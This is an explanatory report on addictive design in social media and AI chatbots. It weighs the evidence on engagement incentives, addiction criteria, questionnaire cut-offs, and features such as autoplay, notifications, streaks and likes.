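# Addictive design in social media and AI tools, and the evidence on attention and learning

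## What the claim says and what would have to be shown

Social media platforms let people post text, pictures and video for others to see. Most show these posts in a feed, a scrolling stream that software arranges differently for each user. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, told investors in its *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) that more than 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day. The AI tools in this debate are mainly chatbots, programs that answer messages in ordinary language. People use them for homework, office work, companionship and much else.

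"Addictive design" usually refers to features that, according to critics, keep people on a product longer than they would choose. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), named four of them: infinite scroll (a feed with no last page), autoplay (the next video starts by itself), push notifications (alerts that reach the phone while the app is closed) and a highly personalised recommender system (software that picks what each person sees). Parents and teachers often also claim that these products wear down the ability to concentrate and learn.

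That is several claims run together. They separate into five, each with its own kind of proof:

1. Companies design the products to increase use. Proof would come from what happens to use when a company adds or removes a feature.
2. Some of that use is compulsive, meaning that it continues despite attempts to stop or despite harm, or unwanted, meaning that people would cut it if they could carry out their own plans. Here one has to compare what people do with what they meant to do.
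3. The makers knew this or intended it. Only internal documents and testimony can settle that.
4. The use harms attention.
5. The use harms learning. For both harms, somebody has to change how much people use the product, or how they use it, and then test them.

Suppose a video app removes its "next page" button, and this raises viewing from 30 minutes a day to 40. The change has increased use, but that doesn't show the extra ten minutes are unwanted, since viewers may simply have found the button a nuisance. A researcher could test this by offering viewers a daily limit and seeing who takes it. Even if half of them did, the managers might not have known that the extra viewing was unwanted. Watching for ten minutes longer than planned may also do no harm beyond the lost time. Conversely, a homework app could leave pupils knowing less even if its makers meant well and its users were happy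 with the time they spent on it.

People who make the claim publicly emphasize different parts of it. Two plaintiffs sued Meta and Snap in 2023, alleging that endless scrolling and other features had kept them hooked and harmed their mental health (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*). Attorneys general from dozens of US states alleged that Meta had released features it knew could hurt young users and had misled the public about the risk. Meta settled while denying the charge (Scientific American's *Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*). The European Commission had already opened a case against TikTok under the Digital Services Act, the EU's rulebook for online platforms, and extended it to Meta in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026). A psychologist told a Tennessee jury that his field widely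 accepts that social media can cause behaviour that looks like addiction, and that social media is a challenge for 15% to 20% of his patients (Law360's *Social Media Use Has Addiction Hallmarks, Meta Jury Told*).

The companies reject the charge, though not always flatly. A Meta safety executive told the Tennessee jury that she could not "rule out" addiction to Instagram but saw no evidence of anything beyond "problematic use" (Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told*). The clinical psychologist Jacqueline Nesi, whom Mike Masnick quotes in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), thinks "addiction" may fit a small number of people but is the wrong word for the vast majority. Free-speech critics object to the legal theory as well as the science. Masnick argues that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial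 decisions about other people's posts as product defects, and Elizabeth Nolan Brown, in Reason's *Another social media 'addiction' trial starts today* (2026), warns that the same approach could be used against religious groups and fast food.

The psychologists disagree less than the word "addiction" suggests. Nesi and the witness in Tennessee could both accept that some people cannot stop and suffer for it. The dispute is over how many such people there are and what to call their condition. The figure of 15% to 20% cannot be used to settle how many, because it comes from patients, who had already sought help. Brown's worry about fast food is about what courts should do, and it would have the same force if every part of the factual claim were true. The lawsuits mostly concern mental health, so a jury that finds for a depressed teenager has not decided anything about attention or exam results.

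### How use turns into money

Engagement is a platform's measure of how much people use it, including time spent, return visits, clicks, replies and shares. Companies that live on advertising depend on it because ads sit between the posts, so a person who scrolls further passes more of them. In the last quarter of 2025, ads in its apps brought Meta $58.1 billion, or 97% of its $59.9 billion revenue. Meta showed 18% more ads than a year earlier and charged 6% more for each on average, which together account for all of the 24% growth in ad revenue, allowing for rounding. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, attributed the rise in the number of ads mainly to engagement and a growing number of users. She also said that improvements to Facebook had raised views of ordinary posts and videos by 7%, and that this had brought the largest quarterly revenue gain from Facebook product launches in two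 years.

Revenue can also grow without more engagement. On the same call, Li said that showing ads to different people at different moments had brought in nearly four times as much as increasing the number of ads on Facebook. Still, Meta has a clear incentive to increase engagement and does not hide it. That incentive can help a court decide where to look, but it cannot establish whether a particular feature makes anyone's use compulsive.

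A subscription fee is the same however often the customer opens the app, but people cancel what they do not use, so the company gains from a habit of coming back. It gains less from very long sessions, and with a chatbot it can lose money on them, because it pays for the computing power used in every reply. Many chatbots also have a free version, which the company hopes will lead users to subscribe or which it may fund with ads. Meta measures engagement with its chatbot, Meta AI, as it does with its feeds. Li reported that personalised replies led to higher engagement in early tests and said that the company would expand them.

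A recommender system is software that predicts what each user will respond to and orders the feed accordingly. In a typical design, it gathers hundreds of candidate posts when the user opens the app, estimates how long she will watch each one and how likely she is to like or share it, combines these estimates into a single score, and puts the highest-scoring posts at the top. It then uses what she does in its next round of estimates. The European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* (2026), said that as a result, the more someone interacts with a type of content, the more of it the feed recommends, even when the content is about sadness or body image.

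What a feed shows depends largely on what goes into the score. A user might tell an app that she wants Spanish lessons, while the software predicts that she will watch a lesson for 20 seconds and a cat clip for 50. A score based on viewing time would rank the cat clip first, but one that gave enough weight to her stated wish would rank the lesson first. European regulators have asked TikTok to give more weight to users' "explicit preferences" and to stop relying on viewing time, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". A Commission official described the investigation as "addressing a business model" that rests mainly on engagement (Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

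Companies measure the effects of such choices with A/B tests, experiments in which random groups of users get different versions of a product. One group might keep autoplay while another has to tap for each video. Because the groups are random, they differ only by chance in other respects, and those differences tend to shrink as the groups grow. Any clear difference in viewing can therefore be attributed to autoplay. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can detect very small effects this way. These tests can measure a feature's effect on engagement quite precisely, but they don't show whether people wanted the extra use unless the company also asks them, or how the feature affects school results, which companies don't normally collect.

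Chatbots generate their replies, whereas social media feeds rank existing posts. A modern chatbot uses a language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, makes the output useful as a reply. The model then composes each answer piece by piece from the conversation so far. The design choices that could prolong use therefore differ from a feed's, and include how warmly the chatbot replies and whether it ends each answer with an offer to do more. A chatbot can also do the user's work, such as writing a pupil's essay, rather than just distracting the pupil from it.

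### Weighing a study

Much of the evidence begins with a correlation, meaning that two things vary together. Suppose heavy Instagram users have lower self-esteem than light users. Instagram may lower self-esteem, or the cause may run the other way, which researchers call reverse causation. *The interplay between social media use and problematic internet usage* raises the possibility that people turn to Instagram to make up for low self-esteem, and adds that heavy use may then deepen their feeling of inadequacy, so that each reinforces the other. A third factor, such as loneliness, may also cause both. A survey taken at a single moment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

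Correlations that favour the platforms have the same weakness. Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation score higher on well-being than those who do not use it. However, teenagers with no accounts are unusual and may differ from the rest in health, family income or how strict their parents are.

The best remedy is a randomised trial, which assigns people to conditions by chance so that later differences can be attributed to the condition. Researchers might pay a randomly chosen half of a group of students to leave a platform for a month, then compare the two halves. An A/B test is a randomised trial that a company runs on its own product. Most trials are short, and the participants are volunteers who know which group they are in, so those who expect to feel better without the app may report that they do. A student who quits a social platform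 while all her friends stay also has a different experience from one whose whole school quits, and a trial of individuals measures only the first.

When researchers can't run a trial, they look for a natural experiment, an outside event that changes some people's use but not others' for reasons unrelated to the people themselves. If one district removes phones from classrooms a year before its neighbour, researchers can estimate the effect by subtracting the neighbour's change in test scores over that year from the district's own. The estimate is reliable only if scores in the two districts would otherwise have changed by the same amount. That assumption would fail if the district acted early because its results were already slipping.

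Studies use different tests, so researchers report effects in standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores are spread. On a test with the usual bell-shaped spread, about two thirds of pupils score within one SD of the average. If the average is 500 points and the SD is 100, a programme that raises scores by 20 points has an effect of 20/100, or 0.2 SD. An average pupil, who starts at the 50th percentile, ahead of half of the others, would move to the 58th, because 58% of scores in a bell curve lie below the point 0.2 SD above the average. In a year group of 100, that pupil would pass about eight others if their scores stayed the same. A loss of 0.2 SD would take the pupil down to the 42nd percentile. The same change moves a pupil past fewer others near the top or bottom, where fewer pupils have similar scores, so a pupil at the 90th percentile who gained 0.2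 SD would rise only to about the 93rd.

Effects that look small for one pupil can matter across a population. If every pupil in a country lost 0.2 SD, the share failing a test that 10% used to fail would rise to about 14%. Comparing figures requires care because an SD depends on who took the test. The same 20 points are a larger effect in a selective school, where scores lie close together, than in a whole country. Each estimate also has a margin of error. A small trial with "no significant effect" and a margin running from a loss of 0.3 SD to a gain of 0.3 SD provides very little evidence about the effect, and does not show that it is zero.

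### Why the tool has to be gone when the test begins

A study of an AI tool can get all of this right and still measure the wrong thing if it scores pupils while they are using the tool. For example, two classes might practise fractions for a month, one of them with a chatbot. The chatbot class gets 90% of the exercises right and the other class 65%. Then both sit a paper test with no devices, and the chatbot class averages 55 points against 60. The chatbot class's practice scores showed how well pupils did with the chatbot's help, and only the paper test measured what they had learned. If the SD on that test is 15 points, the chatbot lowered the class's average by a third of an SD, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 37th.

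Learning is therefore measured by how well people perform once they no longer have the AI tool. A good study also waits some weeks before testing, since pupils can repeat things the same afternoon that they will have forgotten by the end of term. What the comparison class did also matters, because a chatbot that works better than an idle hour may still work less well than a textbook.

Testing these pupils without a chatbot makes sense when they need the skill themselves. A pupil who cannot do fractions will find it hard to notice when a chatbot's answer is wrong, and she will need fractions for next year's algebra. For some other tasks, one can fairly object that pupils will have a chatbot at hand for the rest of their lives and should be tested with it. Someone who just needs a letter translated cares about the translation, so assisted performance is the right thing to measure.

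## Deciding whether heavy use counts as addiction

People who say that social media use is compulsive often call it an addiction, but psychiatrists define that word more strictly than most people do, and they have no agreed criteria for addiction to social media. The closest model is gaming disorder, which the World Health Organization (WHO) includes in the ICD-11, the current edition of its International Classification of Diseases. According to WHO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a person with gaming disorder has impaired control over gaming, gives it increasing priority over other interests and daily activities, and keeps playing, or plays more, despite the harm. The pattern must be severe enough to cause significant impairment, for example in family life, at school or at work, and would normally have lasted at least 12 months.

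The definition does not set a number of hours. A teenager who plays games for five hours a day but keeps up with school and friends, and stops when she has to, does not meet it. *Social Media Use in Youth* (Velez, Rached and colleagues, 2026), a guide for psychiatrists, describes a harder case. Sam, an illustrative patient aged 15, spends six to eight hours a day on social media, mostly in anime fan communities. His marks have fallen, he sleeps badly, he becomes more anxious when his parents try to limit his screen time, and over six months he has seen less of his friends. If a clinician applied the gaming criteria to social media, Sam would probably meet all of them except duration, since six months is well short of the usual year.

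The American Psychiatric Association publishes the other main manual, the Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders, or DSM. Its criteria for gambling disorder require significant impairment or distress and at least four signs from a list within 12 months, according to the State of Connecticut's *DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria*. The signs include needing to bet larger sums for the same excitement, becoming restless or irritable when cutting down, and repeatedly failing to stop.

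The ICD-11 and the American Psychiatric Association's current manual, the DSM-5-TR, both recognise gambling disorder. The ICD-11 also recognises gaming disorder, but the DSM-5-TR lists "internet gaming disorder" only among conditions that need further research. Specialists sometimes misreport the status of gaming disorder. *Engineered Addiction* (Kuntz, 2026) calls it a formal diagnosis in both manuals, while Velez and colleagues write as if neither recognised it. Neither manual has a diagnosis for social media use, but the ICD-11 has a residual category, "other specified disorders due to addictive behaviours". The psychiatrist Marc Potenza told Kuntz that problematic social media use could potentially go there, though a clinician who used the category this way would still have to choose the criteria.

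Psychiatrists planned for the next DSM in 2026 but did not change the current one. The American Psychiatric Association published *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) in January, and in June a vice chair of the committee was still describing its plans at a conference (Psychiatric Times, 2026). Mark Griffiths, a psychologist who has studied behavioural addictions for four decades, expects gaming disorder to be the only behavioural addiction added to the next edition. He believes social media addiction exists, but he said in Live Science's *Should compulsive shopping and gaming be considered an addiction?* that most of the research is of "relatively low quality" and that a new diagnosis would need evidence of effective treatment.

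A court shouldn't read too much into the absence of a social media addiction diagnosis from the DSM. The manual classed pathological gambling with kleptomania and pyromania in 1980 and moved it to the addictions only in 2013, although people had been addicted to gambling before then. But a witness who tells a jury that a plaintiff "has social media addiction" is giving a professional opinion about her symptoms, and another clinician could apply different criteria to her.

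### Scoring the questionnaires

Researchers use questionnaires to count addicted users because they can't interview thousands of people. Most of these questionnaires are based on Griffiths's components model, in which every addiction, to a drug or a behaviour, has the same six components. The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has one question for each component. Respondents rate how often they had each experience in the past year, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often), so totals run from 6 to 30. The table shows paraphrased questions and the answers of an invented student, Ana.

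| Component | Experience in the past year | Ana's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Salience: the activity dominates thought and daily life | Thinking a lot about social media or planning to use it | 4 |
| Tolerance: the person needs more of it for the same effect | Feeling an urge to use it more and more | 3 |
| Mood modification: the person uses it to change how they feel | Using it to avoid thinking about personal problems | 4 |
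| Relapse: attempts to control it fail | Trying to cut down without success | 4 |
| Withdrawal: being without it causes distress | Becoming restless or troubled when unable to use it | 2 |
| Conflict: it damages other parts of life | Using it so much that work or studies suffer | 3 |

A person who scores 20 on a social media addiction scale can count as addicted in one study but not in another. *Social media addiction* classifies anyone who scores 19 or more as addicted, using a threshold from a survey of about 6,000 Hungarian adolescents. *Risk Factors Associated With Social Media Addiction* used a Chinese version of the scale with a cut-off of 24, based on clinical diagnosis. The name of the condition also varies. *Psychometric Properties of Three Simplified Chinese Online-Related Addictive Behavior Instruments* uses the Hungarian threshold of 19 to identify "problematic use".

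Other researchers count symptoms instead of adding up points. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* used a liberal rule, which requires a score of 3 or more on at least four questions, and a conservative one, which requires it on all six. Ana meets the liberal rule with five such answers but fails the conservative one because she scored 2 for withdrawal. Griffiths requires all six components and would call a case like hers problematic at most.

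Cheng, Ebrahimi and Luk (2022), in *Heterogeneity of Prevalence of Social Media Addiction Across Multiple Classification Schemes*, gave the Bergen scale to 573 adults in the UK and 474 in the US. They then scored the same answers under four rules: the liberal and conservative ones, and a stricter version of each that counted only answers of 4 or 5. Depending on the rule, the share of adults classed as addicted ranged from 1% to 15% in the UK and from 0% to 11% in the US.

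Cheng and colleagues recommended the liberal rule, which gives the highest figures, because it agreed in 95% to 96% of cases with the groups that a statistical method had found in the answers. This is weak support because the method and the rule both sorted the same six answers. Their agreement shows that the rule picks out high scorers, but not that a clinician would diagnose them.

Questionnaires also tend to overcount rare conditions. Suppose 20 people in 1,000 are addicted, and a questionnaire correctly flags 18 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the other 980, which is 49 people. The survey would then report a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true one, and only about a quarter of the people flagged would be addicted. This is less of a problem for a doctor, who will interview each of them before making a diagnosis, than for a newspaper that reports the 6.7% as the rate of addiction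 without any interviews to confirm it.

### How many people have symptoms

Many more people call themselves addicted to social media than report symptoms of addiction. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood questioned 380 people in the US who use Instagram, a group that roughly mirrored the app's users there and was 44 years old on average. *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (Nature Asia, 2025) reports that 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% agreed substantially, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. People also say they are addicted to coffee or a television series, so some of the 18% may have meant only that they used Instagram a lot.

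The 2% amounts to about eight people, and with a sample this size the true share could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%. It is also weak evidence about teenagers. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), considers the participants' age the study's most important limitation and would like the study repeated with people aged 12 to 30.

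Anderson and Wood also suspected that the label does harm. In an experiment with 824 other adult users, they asked one group to reflect on their addiction to Instagram before answering questions about their use. That group felt less in control than the others and blamed both themselves and the app more. The experiment measured feelings, so it does not show whether the label makes people scroll more. The researchers partly blame the press, having found 4,383 US news articles with the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 with "social media habit". But few people use the phrase "social media habit", and a count of articles cannot show where users got the idea that they are addicted.

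Surveys of adolescents produce higher figures. The Health Behaviour in School-aged Children (HBSC) study, working with the WHO's European office, reported on almost 280,000 pupils aged 11, 13 and 15 in 44 countries and regions. It classified 11% as problematic users in 2022, up from 7% in 2018. The 2022 rate was 13% among girls and 9% among boys. The definition covers being unable to control use, withdrawal, neglect of other activities and negative consequences in daily life. Chance can hardly explain the rise in such a large sample. But the pupils described their own behaviour in a questionnaire, no clinician examined those classified as problematic users, and the pandemic fell between the two surveys.

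Screen time alone can't show a parent whether a child's heavy use is problematic. In the same survey, pupils who used social media heavily without problematic symptoms reported stronger support from their peers. Velez and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) that found a similar pattern. Intense users reported more support from friends than less active users did, while problematic users reported lower satisfaction with life and school.

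Another meta-analysis that Velez and colleagues cite, covering 507 studies, gave higher worldwide rates of 17% for social media "addiction" and 27% for smartphone "addiction". Because the rate in the British data depended on the scoring rule, an average over hundreds of studies with different scales and cut-offs is hard to interpret.

### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour

In *Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health*, Xiao, Meng, Brown and colleagues (2025) followed 4,285 US children for four years from an average age of 10. In the second, third and fourth years, the children answered questions about compulsive use of phones, social media or video games, difficulty stopping, and distress when they could not use them. The researchers then used a statistical model to group the children by how their scores changed. For social media, 10%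 had high scores and another 31% had scores that rose over time, according to Psychiatric News' *Screentime Addictive Behaviors in Children Common, Tied to Later Suicidality* (2025).

Children whose social media scores rose had 2.14 times the risk of suicidal behaviour of those whose scores stayed low (margin of error 1.61 to 2.85). If 5 in every 100 children with low scores showed suicidal behaviour, about 11 in every 100 with rising scores would. Children with high scores had 2.39 times the risk of those whose scores stayed low. Total screen time at the start of the study was not associated with these outcomes.

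That is a strong correlation in a large sample, and clinicians have good reason to ask about compulsive use. But reverse causation is still possible, since a child who became depressed in the third year could have turned to her phone before Xiao and colleagues assessed suicidal behaviour in the fourth. *Study Finds Addictive Screen Use, Not Total Screen Time*, from the lead researcher's own university, Weill Cornell Medicine, says that the study does not prove causation.

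The finding about screen time is also narrower than that headline suggests. It covers only hours at about age 10, before many children have a social media account, so hours at 13 might still have mattered. The researchers tracked addictive use, by contrast, up to the year they measured the outcome. The groups do not correspond to a diagnosis either. Nearly half of the children fell into the "high" group for mobile phones, and a condition that causes significant impairment cannot plausibly affect half of all young adolescents.

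### The objection that scales make habits look like illness

Psychologists including Joël Billieux and Daniel Kardefelt-Winther object to the way researchers identify new behavioural addictions. A researcher assumes that some popular activity can be addictive, substitutes it for the drug in the criteria for drug addiction and runs a survey. Some respondents will always score high, and the researcher reports a new disorder. *Transdiagnostic or Disorder Specific?* summarises the criticism that this method has produced dozens of "new" addictions, often without carefully checking whether tolerance and withdrawal apply or what harm the activity does. Loscalzo, Giannini and Rice (2022), in *Obsessive-Compulsive Related Disorders*, mention studying too hard as one of the proposed addictions. Following Kardefelt-Winther's advice, Loscalzo and Giannini looked for criteria for it outside the addiction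 model.

The objection is stronger against some of the Bergen questions than others. People also read novels, go running and phone friends to avoid thinking about their problems. Anyone who has just discovered a hobby wants to do more of it. A teenager who is restless without her phone may be missing her friends, which has little to do with drug withdrawal. Yet each of these questions counts as much toward the total as the one about harm to work or studies. A student who answered 1 to that question and 4 to the other five would score 21 and count as addicted under the Hungarian cut-off.

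Clinicians reply that some people clearly have the serious symptoms. *Current Advances in Behavioral Addictions* (2025), a review in the American Journal of Psychiatry, includes problematic social media use among the conditions it describes as clinically relevant, often undiagnosed and in need of active screening. The psychologist Esther Rincón told Science Media Centre Spain that she and her colleagues see "very serious cases", with school failure and family conflict among young people. She added that patients rarely come in saying they are addicted to Instagram; they usually come about another problem, such as anxiety, depression or a substance addiction, and the compulsive use emerges later.

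Sam, the boy in the fan communities, finds his classmates unpredictable and fears their judgement, while people online make him feel safe. Velez and colleagues think that his anxiety and his use probably reinforce each other. "Addiction" would be a poor description of his problem if treating the anxiety alone reduced his use, but a much better one if he recovered from the anxiety and still could not stop. Telling these possibilities apart takes studies that follow people for years, and there are few. *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, a review of gaming, shopping, exercise and three other behaviours, notes a lack of rigorous data on whether such problems last and impair people's lives. It cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary.

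The critics give good reasons to distrust a figure like 17%, but they have not accounted for people who repeatedly try and fail to stop and are losing schooling or sleep as a result. Several experts who accept that social media addiction may exist think it is uncommon. Petros Levounis, a former president of the American Psychiatric Association, told Kuntz that people with an addiction "in a classic sense" may be "a small group". Jacqueline Nesi holds a similar view. In the newsletter quoted by Techdirt, she argues that reserving the word for those few people strengthens the case against the platforms, because applying it to average users shifts attention from the product's design to the individual's diagnosis.

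### Habit, compulsive use and addiction

A habit is something a person does repeatedly in response to a familiar cue, with little or no decision each time. A man who opens Instagram whenever he gets into bed has a habit, and he may be happy with it. If he has resolved to put the phone down at eleven and is still scrolling at one o'clock most nights, his use is compulsive, because it continues despite his attempts to stop. This is true even if he has no diagnosis, and a regulator can still ask whether autoplay is part of the reason.

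To meet the standard used for gaming disorder, he would also have to let Instagram crowd out other interests and daily activities, keep using it despite the harm, and suffer significant impairment at work, at home or elsewhere, normally for at least a year. A high questionnaire score is a reason to check for these signs, but a clinician still has to ask what he has given up, how long the pattern has lasted, and whether something else, such as depression, explains it better.

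## Examining the features that prolong use

Infinite scroll, autoplay and short video prolong use mainly by making each session longer, while push notifications, likes and streaks do so mainly by bringing people back sooner. A personalised feed can do both. These features usually come together, so it is hard to tell how much each one adds. For example, in *Multimodal perceptual curation for cognitive autonomy in Generation Z decision making*, researchers asked Chinese undergraduates to switch from personalised feeds to chronological or subscription feeds for 14 days. They warn that the trial does not isolate the effect of the recommendations, because personalised feeds come with autoplay, notifications and infinite scroll.

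### Endless feeds, autoplay and short clips

A stopping cue is a point at which a product gives the user a natural reason to stop, such as the end of a page. Infinite scroll removes it. A reader who reaches the bottom of a page has to decide whether to load more, but an endless feed has already loaded the next posts, so she continues unless she decides to stop. The designer Aza Raskin built an early version in 2006 to save people from clicking through pages of results, and has since said he regrets it. The European Commission believes that a constant supply of new content puts users into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the Commission's findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

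Outside researchers can't easily remove infinite scroll from Instagram, so some have tested interruptions instead. *Scrolling in the Deep* (2025) showed people a pop-up after 15 minutes of unbroken scrolling and timed how long they took to stop. *Can't Stop* (2026) compared a similar pop-up with visual and vibrating disturbances that grew stronger over three and a half minutes. These designs can show how well an interruption works, but not how many minutes infinite scroll adds, because everyone still had an endless feed. A platform could measure this with an A/B test that gave some users a "load more" button.

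Autoplay removes a similar decision, and there is better evidence for its effect. Television channels also run one programme into the next, but a streaming service can do it with episodes of the same series. On Netflix, the next episode starts after five seconds unless the viewer intervenes. In *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024), researchers recruited 76 regular viewers in the US and told a randomly chosen half to switch autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. They compared everyone's viewing records with those from the previous six months.

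People without autoplay watched 21 minutes less a day than the control group, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter. They also took 24 seconds longer between episodes. The time between sessions did not clearly change, which suggests that autoplay prolongs sessions without making people open Netflix more often. Brennan Schaffner, the lead author, told the University of Chicago that platforms like Netflix try to leave viewers few opportunities to turn to something else.

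A difference of 21 minutes is large for people who had averaged about 50 minutes a day, and the true effect may well be smaller. With 38 people in each group, a few who discovered a new series could shift the average. Both groups watched more than usual during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, so the 21 minutes is the difference between a large increase and a smaller one. The session-length result is easier to interpret because sessions stayed about the same length in the control group and became shorter in the other.

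The way a service selects its suggestions can also affect how much people watch. *WatchLens* (2026) describes a small study in which researchers varied how suggestions were chosen on the page where a video plays, while keeping the feed, the stock of videos and the interface the same. The selection method appeared to affect both whether people went on to another video and how long they watched each one.

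Short videos make it easy to try one more, because a dull clip takes up only a few seconds rather than the evening a dull film would. Vine popularised six-second loops in 2013, and TikTok later combined short clips with an endless personalised feed, which Instagram and YouTube copied. Each clip also gives the recommender system another reaction to learn from, whereas someone who watches two films in an evening provides very few. Clip length is hard to test by itself, because a trial would have to offer the same material cut long and short in an otherwise identical feed.

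### Notifications, streaks and likes

A push notification can start a session that the user had not planned, because she has to decide whether to ignore a message that may be from a friend. BlackBerry phones made instant email alerts popular, and Apple opened push notifications to other companies' iPhone apps in 2009. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* explains that the company's software predicts how likely a person is to want a notification and how likely she is to open Facebook after receiving it.

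Sending more notifications doesn't always increase use. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a post by the company's data team, describes an experiment in which Facebook sent some users only a few notifications for a year. Their use fell at first but slowly recovered, and by the end of the year they were using Facebook more than people who got the usual number. The team attributes this to less disruption and greater satisfaction. An A/B test that ended after a few weeks would have favoured the version with more notifications.

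Instagram's engineers had a similar experience. They had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click, but many people who click would have opened the app anyway. According to Meta (2022), they switched to notifying mainly people who were unlikely to open the app otherwise, which substantially reduced the number of notifications sent with no decline in engagement. Neither post reports the change in time spent on the app, and companies choose which experiments to publish, but both suggest that counting clicks exaggerates how much use notifications create.

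Another option is to deliver notifications in batches. Nicholas Fitz and colleagues (2019), in *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, randomly assigned 237 people to receive notifications as usual, in batches or not at all. People who received them three times a day felt more attentive and more in control of their phones than those who received them as usual. People who received none gained few of these benefits and felt more anxious about missing something. Some notifications are evidently useful, and much of the harm may come from their timing.

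A streak counts the consecutive days someone has used a product. Duolingo, a language app, counts days of practice, and Snapchat counts days on which two friends have sent each other a picture or video. Someone who misses a day after an 80-day streak loses the whole count, and on Snapchat the friend loses it too. In experiments for *On or Off Track* (2023), Jackie Silverman and Alixandra Barasch showed people records of their own past behaviour as either an intact or a broken streak. People who saw an intact streak were more likely to continue than those who saw a broken one, even when both groups had behaved the same way. The display alone therefore affects whether people continue, but the experiments don't measure how much time streaks add to Snapchat use.

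Likes give people who have posted something a reason to come back and check. Facebook added its Like button in 2009. In 2019 Instagram began a test that hid like counts from other viewers, and in 2021 it let all users choose whether to hide them, explaining that people had found the change helpful in some cases and annoying in others. It did not say how the change affected time spent. Because people in the test could still look up the likes on their own posts, the test was better suited to showing whether comparison with others matters than whether people come back to collect likes.

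### Is a feed like a slot machine?

Critics often compare feeds to slot machines, an idea that goes back to research on animals. In *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957), the psychologists Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner reported how pigeons pecked at a disc for grain under different rules. Under a ratio schedule, a pigeon gets grain after a certain number of pecks. Under an interval schedule, it gets grain for the first peck after a certain time has passed, so earlier pecks have no effect. The required number or time can be fixed or unpredictable.

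A pigeon that gets grain after every 50th peck tends to pause after each reward and then peck quickly until the next. If the number averages 50 but is sometimes 5 and sometimes 120, the bird pecks fast and hardly pauses, because any peck might bring grain. This second pattern, in which a reward comes after an unpredictable number of actions, is called a variable-ratio schedule, and slot machines use it too. Rewards available after unpredictable lengths of time also produce steady pecking, but at a slower rate.

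Scrolling resembles a variable-ratio schedule because the next good video may be two swipes away or twenty, and swiping faster reaches it sooner. But a pigeon's peck either earns grain or doesn't, while most videos offer at least a little enjoyment. The experimenter also fixes the pigeon's odds in advance, whereas a recommender system is designed to show only videos that the user will watch. Checking for likes is closer to a variable-interval schedule because likes arrive when other people open the app, so checking ten times in a minute brings no more of them than checking once.

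Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021), in *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, tested whether likes affect how soon people post again. They analysed more than a million posts by 4,168 people on Instagram and three discussion forums. Their model assumes that people weigh the effort of posting against the likes they miss by waiting, and update their expectations after each post. For about 70% of the Instagram users, it explained the timing of posts better than a model without learning. When these users had recently been getting likes at a high rate, they posted again about 18% sooner, a difference of roughly eight hours.

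A popular person might post more for other reasons, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 176 people 25 minutes to post memes (joke pictures with captions) whenever they wanted, and changed the number of likes per post halfway through. People waited about 11% longer between posts when each one got 0 to 9 likes than when it got 10 to 19. This shows that more likes can make people post faster, at least over 25 minutes.

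The result does not show that social media works like a slot machine. As Lindström and colleagues note, the model makes the same prediction for ratio and interval schedules. They also studied posting, but people spend much of their time on these apps looking at other people's posts. They say their data do not directly show whether intense use is addictive. To test the slot-machine idea, researchers would have to show two groups the same videos, with the good ones at regular positions for one group and unpredictable positions for the other, and compare how long each group kept scrolling.

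Later work suggests that habit also matters. Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, studied 2,696 users of Twitter (now X). A model that combined learning from likes with a tendency to keep posting at one's recent pace fitted the data better than Lindström's. More frequent posters relied more on habit, and younger people responded more to likes. The researchers found no clear relationship between these patterns and well-being.

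*Youths' sensitivity to social media feedback* found that adolescents on Instagram adjusted their posting to likes faster than adults did. In an experiment, a drop in likes also lowered adolescents' mood more than adults'. Yet the adolescents posted less often, every 2.2 days on average compared with every 1.3 days for the adults. A lawyer who infers heavier use from greater sensitivity to rewards would therefore need further evidence.

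### How designers learned these ideas

Many product designers learned about behavioural psychology through B. J. Fogg, who founded the Persuasive Technology Lab at Stanford University in 1998 and published *Persuasive Technology* in 2003. In his behaviour model, a person acts when motivation, ability and a prompt come together. For example, when a user gets a notification about a friend's video, her interest in the friend is the motivation, the notification is the prompt, and watching takes very little ability because the video starts with one tap. Designers often find it easier to reduce the effort than to increase the motivation. In 2007 Fogg taught a class in which students built Facebook apps that reached millions of people within weeks. Mike Krieger, one of Instagram's founders, had also studied with him.

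Nir Eyal turned similar ideas into a manual, *Hooked* (2014), subtitled "How to Build Habit-Forming Products". He describes a loop of four steps: trigger, action, variable reward and investment. On a photo app, a bored user (trigger) opens the feed (action), finds a few pictures she likes among many she doesn't (variable reward), and follows a new account or posts her own picture (investment). The new account improves her next feed, and comments on her picture bring her back, so the loop starts again. With repetition, boredom alone prompts her to open the app.

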